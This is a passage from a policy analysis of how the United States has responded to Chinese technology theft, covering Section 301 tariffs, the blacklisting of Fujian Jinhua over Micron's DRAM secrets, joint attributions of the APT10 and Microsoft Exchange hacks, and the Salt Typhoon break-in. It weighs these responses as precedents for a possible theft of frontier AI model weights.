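A real theft would probably fall between the two. The pledge does not require commercial advantage to be the only or even the main purpose, so American officials could argue that any intention to share the weights with Chinese companies was enough to break it. Beijing could answer that the PLA took them for defence and that companies benefited later. A breach would depend on intent, which would be as hard to prove from later events as it was at Linwei Ding's trial. Intelligence agencies might have intercepted orders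 that showed the intent, but they would often be reluctant to publish them.

Washington could ask for a new pledge not to steal frontier models for any purpose, perhaps through the AI dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026. It would then have to accept the same limit on its own spying against Chinese AI developers, which American intelligence agencies would probably resist. The conditions that produced the 2015 pledge would also be hard to recreate. American officials had identified particular companies to punish, and Xi wanted a smooth state visit on a fixed date. After a theft of weights, officials might not know which companies had them. A new pledge also would not affect any copy China already held.

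## Section 301 tariffs and the blacklisting of Fujian Jinhua

On 18 August 2017, while both governments still said they were keeping the 2015 pledge, US Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer opened a Section 301 investigation into how China acquired American technology. It led to tariffs on most of what China sells to the United States. The tariffs were meant to make Beijing change its policies. In October 2018, during the tariff dispute, the Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, cutting it off from American equipment to stop it from making memory chips with technology that probably came from the American firm Micron.

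### The 2018 findings and the $50 billion estimate

Lighthizer published his findings on 22 March 2018. Only one of the four practices he described was hacking. The Trade Representative's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* summarises the other three. China used joint-venture requirements, limits on foreign ownership and official approvals to press American companies to hand over technology. Foreign carmakers, for instance, could own at most half of a car factory in China at the time, so a Chinese partner worked with their designs every day. China's licensing rules also kept American companies from setting market terms when they sold technology to Chinese buyers. Finally, China directed its firms to buy American companies to acquire their technology.

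Lighthizer had detailed evidence of the hacking but weaker evidence of forced technology transfer. Companies are mostly pressured in private to hand over technology, and those that want to keep selling in China seldom complain on the record, so investigators relied heavily on surveys and confidential interviews. In a 2017 US-China Business Council survey, 19% of respondents said they had been asked to transfer technology in the previous three years. The economist Stephen Roach (2026), in *The USTR Strikes Again*, still dismisses all the findings as "unsubstantiated allegations". His criticism is too strong for the hacking evidence, but it is reasonable for the scale of forced transfer, which nobody has measured well.

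A team of government experts and economists put the damage to the United States at an average of $50 billion a year over three years. The fact sheet does not give their method. The figure covers all four practices together, so it does not show how much came from hacking and how much from, say, unfavourable licences.

Lighthizer then chose a 25% tariff on about $50 billion of Chinese goods. The matching numbers measure different things, because this $50 billion is the value of the imports, and the tariff on them raises at most $12.5 billion. Officials picked goods that benefited from Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to lead in advanced industries, and did not have to show that any of them contained stolen technology.

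According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* (2018), President Trump had also ordered a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the licensing rules. China repealed the main provisions in dispute in March 2019, and the United States asked the WTO to pause the case that June, according to sources cited in the Cato Institute's *Unfair Trade or Unfair Protection*. China made this concession, one of its clearest, while facing both tariffs and litigation, so it cannot be attributed to the tariffs alone.

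### The tariff rounds

| Start | Main goods | Annual imports covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2018 | Industrial machinery, aircraft parts, electrical equipment | $34 billion | 25% |
| 23 August 2018 | Semiconductors, plastics, chemicals, railway equipment | $16 billion | 25% |
| 24 September 2018 | Furniture, luggage, food, computer parts | $200 billion | 10%, then 25% from May 2019 |
| 1 September 2019 | Clothing, shoes, televisions | About $120 billion | 15%, then 7.5% from February 2020 |

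The first two rounds make up the $50 billion in Lighthizer's plan. Trump ordered the third after China retaliated with its own tariffs, so the retaliation was at least part of the reason for taxing four-fifths of the goods covered by the end of 2018. In November 2018 Lighthizer's office reported that China "fundamentally has not altered" its practices. The National Taxpayers Union's *What Have U.S. Officials Learned from Section 301 Tariffs on China* cites that conclusion to argue that the tariffs were failing. They had been in place for only four months, a short time for industrial policy to change, but they had already set off a trade war.

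### The Phase One deal

The United States and China signed a partial settlement, known as Phase One, on 15 January 2020. Its chapter on intellectual property mostly required China to change its courts and policing. China agreed that individuals as well as companies could be liable for stealing trade secrets, and that breaking into a computer counted as a way of stealing them. Once an owner produced reasonable evidence of theft in a civil case, the accused would have to disprove it. Owners would no longer have to prove a financial loss before the police could open a criminal investigation.

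In a separate chapter on technology transfer, China promised to stop requiring or pressing American companies to hand over technology in return for market access, official approvals or other advantages. It also promised not to direct or support certain purchases of foreign technology companies. The deal therefore touched on all of Lighthizer's findings except the state's own hacking. An American company that lost its designs to MSS hackers could in theory use the new trade-secret rules, but it would have to persuade a Chinese court to rule against the country's own intelligence service.

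In return, Washington halved the tariff rate on the fourth round and cancelled a fifth round, on phones and laptops. The other tariffs stayed. China also pledged to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown later calculated that it bought less than 60% of the total it had committed to.

*Comments on the Section 301 Investigation of China's Implementation of Commitments* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours a tough line on China, argues that Beijing broke every part of the deal, including the sections on intellectual property and technology transfer. The claim is easiest to check for China's purchases, which appear in trade statistics. No comparable record shows how often officials still privately press companies for technology.

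### Who paid

Economists soon had good data on the tariffs' cost. *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019), by Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein, used monthly American customs records for thousands of products from each supplying country. If an exporter charges a price *p* and the tariff rate is *t*, the importer pays *p*(1 + *t*). The paper compared goods whose tariffs had risen with goods whose tariffs had not, to see how far *p* fell.

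Chinese exporters hardly lowered their prices in response to the tariffs. A part that cost $100 before a 25% tariff therefore cost the importer about $125 afterwards. To absorb the whole tariff, the exporter would have had to cut its price to $80. By December 2018, American buyers were paying an estimated $3.2 billion a month in additional tax. The economy was losing an estimated $1.4 billion a month more because buyers went without goods or turned to more expensive suppliers.

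Pablo Fajgelbaum, Pinelopi Goldberg, Patrick Kennedy and Amit Khandelwal reached the same result on prices in *The Return to Protectionism* (2020), with data up to April 2019. They used the tariff changes to estimate how buyers and sellers responded to prices, then put those estimates into a model of the American economy. Companies and consumers who bought imports lost $51 billion a year, or 0.27% of national income. Tariff revenue and gains to American producers offset most of that loss, leaving a net loss of $7.2 billion. China's retaliation fell hardest on workers in strongly Republican counties, many of them in farming areas.

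Both studies also included the 2018 tariffs on steel, aluminium, washing machines and solar panels, some of which applied to many countries. The US International Trade Commission separately estimated that the China tariffs raised the value of production in the affected American industries by an average of 0.4% a year, partly by raising prices, according to USTR's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* (2024).

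None of this research measures theft. Customs records track goods that cross a border, not files that an engineer copies in Ohio. To test the tariffs' effect on theft in the same way, economists would need a regular count of thefts by industry, so that they could compare industries with high and low tariffs. No such count exists, and one based on detected intrusions would have the same flaws as FireEye's.

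Because Chinese exporters barely cut their prices, the tariffs hurt them mainly by reducing their sales. China's share of American imports fell from 21.6% in 2017 to 13.7% in 2023, though some Chinese parts now arrive inside products assembled in Vietnam or Mexico. The review cites a former Chinese official who estimated the cost to China at up to 0.5% of GDP. But exporters that hadn't stolen technology faced the same tariffs as those that had, so individual companies had almost no reason to stop stealing.

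### The 2024 review and the tariffs in late 2026

Lighthizer's successor, Katherine Tai, published the review in May 2024. It credits the tariffs with encouraging China to ban officials from forcing companies to transfer technology and to drop joint-venture requirements in some industries. But it calls many of the reforms superficial and concludes that China had "become more aggressive" in acquiring foreign technology, especially by hacking. Tai justified keeping the tariffs on the grounds that they had moved China in the right direction, but not far enough.

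Her evidence that hacking had worsened is weaker than the wording suggests. The review's executive summary counts at least 31 people and organisations charged since January 2018 with obtaining intellectual property for China, but charges are a poor measure of how much theft occurs. The summary also cites CrowdStrike's estimate that China accounted for 67% of state-sponsored intrusions in the year to mid-2021. A single year's share cannot show a rise, and it can be high because other states hacked less. The review still undermines any claim that the tariffs stopped the thefts, because the officials who administered them did not make that claim.

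Tai proposed raising the tariff on electric vehicles from 25% to 100%, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. to Continue Section 301 Tariffs* (2024). The tariff on semiconductors rose from 25% to 50% on 1 January 2025. Her list also included syringes, face masks and dockside cranes, which have more to do with American dependence on Chinese factories than with stolen technology.

The original technology-transfer tariffs were still in force in late 2026, alongside several newer ones. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February, and his administration began replacing them with Section 301 tariffs on other grounds, as the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains. Most Chinese goods have been subject to an additional 12.5% tariff over forced labour since July. In November the Trade Representative proposed another tariff, over excess factory capacity,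 that would bring the combined rate of these two tariffs to 20%. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) notes that the combined rate could reach 40% if talks with Beijing fail, and that the technology-transfer tariffs would still be charged in addition.

Those tariffs have also become bargaining chips. The Tribune's *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9* (2026) reports that in November the Trade Representative extended exemptions for 178 categories of goods until January 2027, citing "ongoing discussions with China". A separate new tariff on Chinese chips is set at 0% until June 2027, and the government has not yet announced the rate after that. Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?* points out that this lets Trump adjust the later rate to the state of the trade truce. Trade bargaining has also held back sanctions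 over hacking. If Washington raised tariffs after the theft of a frontier model, Beijing might struggle to tell whether the increase was a penalty for the theft or another move in the trade negotiation.

### How Micron's designs left the company

Micron is the only American maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and in 2018 it had 20% to 25% of the world market. China's government had made DRAM a national priority, and in February 2016 it set up Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company, solely to produce DRAM. Jinhua had money for a factory but no technology of its own.

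Jinhua's partner was United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that made logic chips for other firms and had no DRAM business either. In 2015 UMC hired Stephen Chen, who had been president of a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan. He arranged for Jinhua to pay UMC to develop DRAM technology, which the two companies would share. Chen also recruited former colleagues. One of them, Kenny Wang, downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving Micron, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018).

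UMC later admitted much of what followed. Its IT department found Micron's material on the computer of another recruit, J.T. Ho. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so employees could read Micron's files without the department noticing. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules for the memory. These rules set how small and close together a chip's features can be, and manufacturers normally work them out through long, expensive trials.

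When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide notes, USB drives and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network machines. Chen became president of Jinhua that month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*.

Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California in December 2017. The two companies answered with patent suits in China. In July 2018, before the US government had taken any public action, a court in Fuzhou temporarily barred Micron's Chinese subsidiaries from selling some of its products (WorldECR, 2018).

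### The Entity List and the empty factory

The Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. Its suppliers could still apply for export licences, but officials would review the applications with a presumption of denial. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), a committee of departments could add a company by majority vote, without giving notice or inviting comments, but needed a unanimous vote to remove one.

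Officials based the decision on a "significant risk" that Jinhua would become involved in activities contrary to national security, not on the theft itself. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), Jinhua was about to add a great deal of DRAM production, probably with American technology, which threatened the survival of American firms that supply memory for military systems. The stolen designs were part of that argument, but officials did not have to decide who had taken them or what Jinhua knew.

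Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that staff from Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, left Jinhua's factory the day Washington announced the ban. Two other American suppliers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers. The Dutch firm ASML pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Slow And Cautious Start To 2019 For Memory Manufacturers*, the factory had cost almost $6 billion and had been close to trial production.

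UMC broke up its DRAM team, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua returned to Taiwan (Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*). In January 2019, the Financial Times reported that Jinhua was running out of imported materials and would stop production in March. A factory still needs replacement parts, chemicals and specialists after its main machines are in place, so Jinhua could not continue production with its designs alone.

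### A guilty plea and an acquittal

Two days after the listing, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Jinhua, UMC, Chen, Ho and Wang, and filed a civil suit to keep products made with the secrets out of the United States. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecutors in their case against Jinhua. UMC (2020) said prosecutors would in return drop the charge of conspiring to commit economic espionage. Trump had told the United Nations a year earlier that the designs were worth up to $8.7 billion, so the fine was less than 1% of that figure.

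Even with UMC's help, prosecutors failed to convict Jinhua. Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted the company on 27 February 2024 after a trial without a jury. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that she concluded prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. Her one-page written order does not discuss her reasons (Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024)). UMC's plea established that UMC had held stolen secrets, but prosecutors had to prove Jinhua's guilt separately. Micron had already settled with Jinhua, in December 2023 according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

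By then Jinhua had been on the blacklist for more than five years. Officials had linked the danger it posed to allegedly stolen technology, but a court did not find that Jinhua had stolen it. No judge had reviewed the evidence before the factory stopped. In the government's defence, an export licence is a permission and the Entity List is legally a precaution, so a company can be a risk without being guilty. But Jinhua depended on imported machines, so the distinction between a precaution and a punishment made little practical difference to it. After a theft of model weights, officials would have even more reason to act before the evidence was complete, and would be more likely to blacklist the wrong lab.

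### China's restrictions on Micron and the rise of CXMT

In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The ban came seven months after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and was more likely a response to those controls than to the listing of Jinhua four and a half years earlier, though the Daily Journal calls it retaliation for the listing. Micron was probably an easy target because Chinese buyers could turn to South Korean suppliers. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop selling server chips to data centres in China.

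The blacklisting also did not keep China out of the DRAM industry. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in the same year as Jinhua with the same aim, had 9% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Jinhua survived too, and by late 2024 the Asian trade press described it as selling an older type of DRAM at low prices.

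Commerce did not list CXMT in 2018, so CXMT could keep buying the kind of machines that Jinhua no longer could. CXMT's greater success suggests that the blacklisting seriously damaged Jinhua, though with only two companies to compare, it is hard to rule out that CXMT had better management or technology. South Korean prosecutors have since charged former Samsung employees with leaking memory technology to CXMT. Shutting down one suspected beneficiary evidently did not discourage others from using the same method.

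Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used in AI chips, in large volumes. American rules bar the three leading producers from selling it to China, so restricting a whole class of technology has had effects that blacklisting a single company could not have had.

### Tariffs and blacklisting compared

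| | Section 301 tariffs | Blacklisting of Fujian Jinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Target | About $370 billion of annual imports, whoever made them | One company |
| Speed | Ten and a half months from the start of the investigation to the first tariff | About three years after Chen joined UMC; suppliers left within days of the listing |
| Standard of proof | A finding that China's practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce | Reasonable cause to believe that the company posed a significant risk |
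| Cost to the United States | Nearly all of the tariff, plus exports lost to retaliation | Equipment sales to one customer |
| Effect on use of the stolen technology | None directly | Stopped the factory before mass production |

On this record, blacklisting is a better tool than tariffs against a known beneficiary of theft, because it cost less and interfered with the use of the stolen designs. It worked on Jinhua partly because the company's nearly finished factory still needed foreign engineers. A Chinese lab that stole a frontier model might already own enough chips to run it, and those chips would keep working after the lab was blacklisted. The lab could also use chips in data centres abroad, the subject of a new American rule in November 2026.

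Blacklisting would still make it harder for the lab to buy more chips. But if the thief were a company already on the list, such as Zhipu, the Commerce Department could do little more to restrict its purchases.

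## Joint attributions of APT10 and the Microsoft Exchange hack

On 20 December 2018, the United States and several allies blamed China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) for APT10's hacking of companies around the world. In July 2021 a larger group, which included the European Union and NATO, criticised China after hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers. The second accusation came much sooner after the hacking than the first, but neither came with American sanctions. A joint accusation is easy to make and needs no trial, so it would probably be among the first things Washington tried after a theft of model weights.

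### How APT10 entered through service providers

Many companies pay a managed service provider to run their computer systems remotely. The provider's administrators have passwords that work on the clients' networks, so a hacker who steals those passwords can log in to those networks as an administrator.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes how, from about 2014, the group known as APT10 broke into service providers to steal their clients' files. The group first installed password-stealing malware, disguised as ordinary operating-system files, on a provider's computers, then used the administrators' passwords to reach the clients' computers. It packed useful files into encrypted archives and moved them to computers belonging to the provider or another client before sending them to its own machines.

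Security researchers called the campaign Cloud Hopper. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2019) identified eight affected providers, including IBM, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Fujitsu. *Inside the West’s failed fight against China’s ‘Cloud Hopper’ hackers* (The Star, 2019) reports that suspected Chinese hackers broke into the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, a client of one of the providers, five times between 2014 and 2017. HPE told clients they were safe while the hackers were getting back into their networks, according to Computing's report on a Wall Street Journal investigation. An AI developer that rents computers from a cloud company could also be breached through its provider, if the provider's administrators can reach the machines that hold the weights.

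The indictment charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin. Prosecutors said they acted in association with the city's MSS bureau. The service-provider campaign had victims in at least 12 countries. In an earlier campaign, which began around 2006, APT10 broke into more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. It also took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which is traditional espionage.

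Officials spoke of cheating and stolen intellectual property, but prosecutors charged only conspiracy to break into computers, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft. These charges, like the break-in charges of 2014, did not require proof of a trade secret.

### What the allies said in 2018

Segal (2018), in *Cyber Week in Review*, counted eleven countries that issued statements of their own. Many blamed APT10, but they differed in how closely they tied the group to the Chinese state.

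Britain separated the technical finding from the political one. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* reports that the country's cyber security agency was almost certain APT10 had carried out the campaign, and thought it "highly likely" that the group had a lasting relationship with the MSS. Ministers then made the "judgement" that the MSS was responsible, based on that assessment and "the broader context". This was the first time Britain had publicly blamed part of the Chinese government for a hacking campaign.

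The Australian Government was more direct, describing APT10 as "acting on behalf of" the MSS in *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018). New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, wrote in *Cyber campaign attributed to China* that it had "established links" between the MSS and the campaign. Canada also blamed China, though less forcefully than some of its allies, according to IMOA's *Canada joins U.S., U.K. in calling out China for state-sponsored hacking campaign*. These three countries, the United Kingdom and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

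Outside that alliance, the statements were weaker. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Japan condemned APT10 and reminded China that all G20 members had promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking. The title of Japan's statement, listed in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Releases Archive December 2018* (2018), refers only to "a group based in China". Denmark, Sweden and Finland tweeted that they shared the concerns. France and Germany also had victims but had not yet reacted when The China Project's *Trade war, day 168* (2018) was published the next day.

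Even US departments differed in how firmly they accused China of breaking its 2015 pledge. Secretary of State Pompeo and Homeland Security Secretary Nielsen (2018) wrote in *Joint Statement* that they were "concerned that this activity violates" the pledge, while the Justice Department said outright that it did. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless" and demanded that Washington withdraw the charges, according to BloombergQuint's *Hacking Case Adds to Trump's China Campaign and Trade Deal Risks*.

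### The missing American sanctions and the European ones

Hours before the announcement, The Washington Post reported that sanctions were also expected. None came, reportedly because Treasury Secretary Mnuchin feared they would harm the trade talks. The China newsletter Sinocism reported that there had also been talk of naming the state-owned companies that benefited from the thefts. Dropping that idea may have mattered more than dropping sanctions on the hackers, because the threat to companies had prompted Beijing to act in 2015.

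The accounts of Mnuchin's role come from unnamed sources, but a similar report followed seven years later. According to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025), the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Washington, to protect a trade truce, had halted plans to sanction the MSS over another hacking campaign.

The European Union imposed the first sanctions over APT10 on 30 July 2020. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) listed Huaying Haitai and two of its employees, Zhang Shilong and Gao Qiang, but not Zhu Hua. The American indictment had not charged Gao. The sanctions banned the two men from travelling to the EU, froze any assets they or the company had there, and prohibited Europeans from providing them with funds.

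These were the EU's first sanctions for hacking. The EU had no legal framework for such sanctions until May 2019, which explains part of the 19-month delay. A spokesperson told Global Trade Review (*EU imposes first-ever cyber sanctions*) that officials had also discussed an "evidence package" in working groups, and that making the analysis solid took time.

The same decision listed a unit of Russian military intelligence by name, but no Chinese state body. Caution towards a major trading partner is one possible reason. The evidence may also have been different, because Dutch intelligence had caught Russian officers in The Hague trying to hack the international chemical-weapons watchdog, while nobody had caught an MSS officer in Europe directing APT10.

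### How selective spying became a mass break-in

Exchange is Microsoft's software for running email on an organisation's own servers. In early 2021, hackers were using four flaws in it that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Together, the flaws let them get past the login and place a small file called a web shell on the server. They could then send commands to the web shell over the internet, even after the server's owner had fixed the flaws.

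For most of January and February, the hackers seemed to choose targets selectively and steal email quietly. In late February, shortly before Microsoft released its fix, they began putting web shells on almost any Exchange server they could find. They may have learned that a fix was coming and rushed to get in first, though this is not established. About 140,000 servers were hit worldwide, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks*. The FBI later put the number of affected American organisations at more than 12,700.

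Microsoft released a fix for the Exchange flaws on 2 March 2021 and attributed the early attacks to a Chinese state group that it called Hafnium. Many server owners installed the fix without finding the web shells that attackers had already left on their servers. In April a federal court in Houston allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned American servers and remove the web shells. Agents copied each one as evidence, then sent it a command to delete itself. They did not repair the flaws or remove other malware.

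This was the most practical of the American responses, because it took away access that the hackers still had. But it depended on the web shells being on American computers, and no American warrant can delete a copy of model weights in Shanghai. A similar warrant might help in the first hours of a theft if the thieves temporarily stored the weights on a hijacked American server, as APT10 stored stolen data on its other victims' computers.

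### The statement of 19 July 2021

The White House (2021) said "with a high degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with the MSS had exploited the Exchange flaws before Microsoft fixed them. The other Five Eyes countries made similar findings, and Japan said it strongly supported them, according to The China Project's *U.S. and allies accuse China of ‘malicious cyber activity’*. Fortune (2021) reported that the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, said China could expect to be held to account if it did not stop its "systematic cyber sabotage".

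The EU denounced hacking from China as contrary to the norms of responsible state behaviour. NATO's 30 members condemned malicious cyber activity in general and "acknowledged" the allies' statements blaming China. This wording let a government join NATO's statement without itself having concluded that China was responsible.

On the same day, the Justice Department announced charges against four people, three of them MSS officers. The case concerned a campaign by another group, APT40, whose alleged targets included Ebola vaccine research. Washington announced no sanctions on China, although three months earlier it had sanctioned Russia over the SolarWinds hack.

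| | APT10 | Microsoft Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Date of joint naming | 20–21 December 2018 | 19 July 2021 |
| Delay | More than 20 months after Britain published guidance on the campaign | Four and a half months after Microsoft disclosed the flaws |
| United States | Hackers associated with the MSS | Hackers affiliated with the MSS, with high confidence |
| Britain | MSS responsible | Chinese government must end its "cyber sabotage" |
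| Australia | APT10 acted for the MSS | Similar to the American finding |
| New Zealand | Links to the MSS | Similar to the American finding |
| Canada | China responsible, in milder language than some allies | Similar to the American finding |
| Japan | Condemned a group based in China | Strongly supported the findings |
| EU | General call in April 2019 to stop such thefts | Criticised hacking from China |
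| NATO | No statement | Acknowledged its members' findings |
| Criminal charges on the day | Two people | Four people, over another campaign |
| Sanctions | None from the United States; EU sanctions on two men and a company after 19 months | None announced with the statement |

Governments probably agreed faster in 2021 because Microsoft had immediately named a suspect, victims in many countries could check their own servers, and the Five Eyes governments had already publicly named the MSS.

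### Sanctions over APT31 and the arrest of Xu Zewei

In March 2024 the United States and Britain finally combined a joint accusation with sanctions, which targeted a Wuhan company and two men linked to APT31, another group that both governments tied to the MSS. The UK government's *UK holds China state-affiliated organisations and individuals responsible for malicious cyber activity* concerned two campaigns against parliamentarians and democratic institutions. Britain's strongest response followed political spying rather than the theft of trade secrets.

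Xu Zewei, by contrast, has had to face an American court, because Italy extradited him to Houston on nine counts in April 2026, nine months after his arrest in Milan. Prosecutors say he worked for Shanghai Powerock, a private company that hacked for the government, and took orders from the Shanghai bureau of the MSS. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese National Extradited Over Silk Typhoon Cyber Campaign*, he entered a Texas university's network in February 2020 and was later told to take the emails of scientists studying COVID-19. He allegedly joined the Exchange campaign late that year. KRIS-TV's *Chinese national extradited to the US to face charges* reports that the victims included a second Texas university and an international law firm. Prosecutors had not proved these allegations in court when Xu arrived. A second man, Zhang Yu, is still at large.

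An FBI official quoted in Help Net Security's *Alleged Chinese hacker extradited to US over cyberattacks targeting COVID-19 research* (2026) warned that other contractors "face the same risk" as Xu Zewei. The risk is real for contractors who travel to Europe, but Xu was not arrested until more than four years after the Exchange hack.

The case also suggests why the campaign may have spread so widely. American officials say that Chinese contractors break into many computers, offer what they find to the government, and sell the rest to others. If so, a contractor has a reason to enter every server he can, whether or not the MSS wants access to it. This practice would also complicate a response to stolen weights, because a contractor might take a model without orders and then look for a buyer.

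### Whether joint naming builds norms

Governments that accuse a hacker together hope to establish a rule that many countries will defend. They made some progress between the 2018 statement on APT10 and the 2021 statement on the Exchange hack. NATO denounced alleged Chinese hacking for the first time in July 2021, according to Security Magazine. The day after the Exchange statement, Japan went further than it had in 2018. Its government spokesman said the Chinese government was "highly likely" to be behind APT40's attacks on Japanese companies (Umekawa, 2021, *Japan govt says companies targeted by China-backed cyber hacking group*).

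But the governments defended a different rule each time. In 2018 they cited China's promises not to steal commercial secrets. Much of the Exchange hacking was email theft, which those promises allow for political purposes. So in 2021 the governments objected more to the reckless methods, which left thousands of servers open to other intruders. A careful theft of one AI model for the Chinese military would not clearly break either rule.

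China has shown little sign of accepting the norm. The MSS allegedly directed the Exchange campaign about two years after the allies blamed it for APT10. In *UK warns of Chinese global cyber attacks* (2020), the UK government warned of attacks on supercomputers, telecoms companies and home-working systems. The victims in the American cases of March 2025 included the US Treasury, which had disclosed a breach in late 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

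APT10's own record is harder to interpret. The group may have broken up in its original form, as CrowdStrike found, but Japanese police blame MirrorFace, a group believed to be associated with APT10, for 210 attacks since 2019, according to Asia News Network's *Chinese hacking group has launched over 200 cyberattacks* (2025). MirrorFace's targets included Japan's space agency and its foreign and defence ministries. If the two groups share people or tools, the accusations changed how APT10 operates more than what it does. But much of MirrorFace's activity looks like traditional espionage, so it does not show that China kept stealing commercial secrets at the same rate.

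These cases can't show how much hacking there would have been without the statements, but they do rule out the strongest claim for joint naming, that exposure by many countries would be enough to make the MSS stop. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that joint action can help potential victims protect themselves. The 2021 statement came with technical advice on blocking the hackers, which could help whatever Beijing thought of it, and a larger group of countries issued a similar joint advisory in 2025.

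### Why allies differ

The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021) warned that differences between the partners could weaken their response to China. Some of these differences come from trade. Segal noted in December 2018 that Germany's top cyber security official saw no reliable evidence against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Segal suggested that Germany might be cautious because replacing Huawei's equipment would be expensive. The same concern could make a government reluctant to accuse China of hacking.

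Fear of retaliation against citizens may also matter. China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, ten days before the APT10 statements. Canada had an obvious reason not to provoke China that week, though its milder wording may have had other causes.

Procedure also affects the wording of joint statements. The EU needs its member governments to agree on a common foreign-policy position, and NATO works by consensus, so the most reluctant member has a large say in the text. A government can also go further in practice than in a joint statement. Italy belonged to both organisations when they issued their cautious statements in 2021, and five years later it handed Xu Zewei over to the United States.

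### What proof allies would need after a theft of weights

Allies could draw on their own evidence of both campaigns. The NZ Herald reported that New Zealand's GCSB had known about the APT10 campaign since early 2017 and had worked with the local branches of affected providers. The Exchange hackers attacked servers in many countries. A theft of model weights might have only one victim, an American company, and leave no trace in any allied country. The United States would then have to share much more of its own evidence with allies.

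To attribute a theft of model weights to China, the United States would first have to show that the weights had left the developer. The developer's network records could show how much data went out, when, and to which address. Companies usually prefer not to reveal such records because the records also expose security weaknesses.

The allies would then want evidence of who took the file. Malware and server addresses are the easiest evidence to share, and an allied agency can compare them with intrusions it has seen. Outside experts also expect technical evidence. In the same week as the APT10 charges, the security firm Area 1 blamed the Chinese military for stealing EU diplomatic cables, and Segal reports that several experts were unpersuaded because the firm had published too little of it. If an employee had carried the weights out, there might be no malware to compare, and the allies would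 have to rely on interviews, travel records and messages.

Linking the thief to the MSS or the PLA would be harder. The best evidence might be an intercepted order or information from a human source. Washington could show this to the other Five Eyes governments fairly safely, but would hesitate to share it with every member of the EU or NATO. Those organisations might therefore support a vaguer statement, as they did in 2021. EU sanctions would need stronger evidence, because people who are sanctioned can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

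A Chinese model that behaved like the stolen one would be weak evidence that its weights were stolen, because distillation can also make one model resemble another. Comparing the two models' weights would be much more convincing, but it would require a copy of the Chinese model. A lab that kept the stolen weights on its own servers would have no reason to provide one.

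## The response to Salt Typhoon and the calls to strike back

The hacking campaign that reportedly went unpunished in December 2025 to protect a trade truce was a break-in at American telephone companies. The hackers were a Chinese state group that Microsoft and the US government call Salt Typhoon. The break-in became public in early October 2024. The targets included Donald Trump, who won the presidential election a month later. He therefore had a personal reason to retaliate, and some of his advisers wanted to. Yet by late November 2026 the US government was known to have sanctioned only one company over the campaign.

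### What the hackers reached

On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, which show who called whom and when. The hackers had also obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance.

The third loss may have been the most damaging. A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can listen in. According to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025), the hackers broke into the systems that several companies used to handle court-ordered wiretaps. Beijing could use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. ASIS International reported that the FBI declined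 to say whether the hackers had reached classified material.

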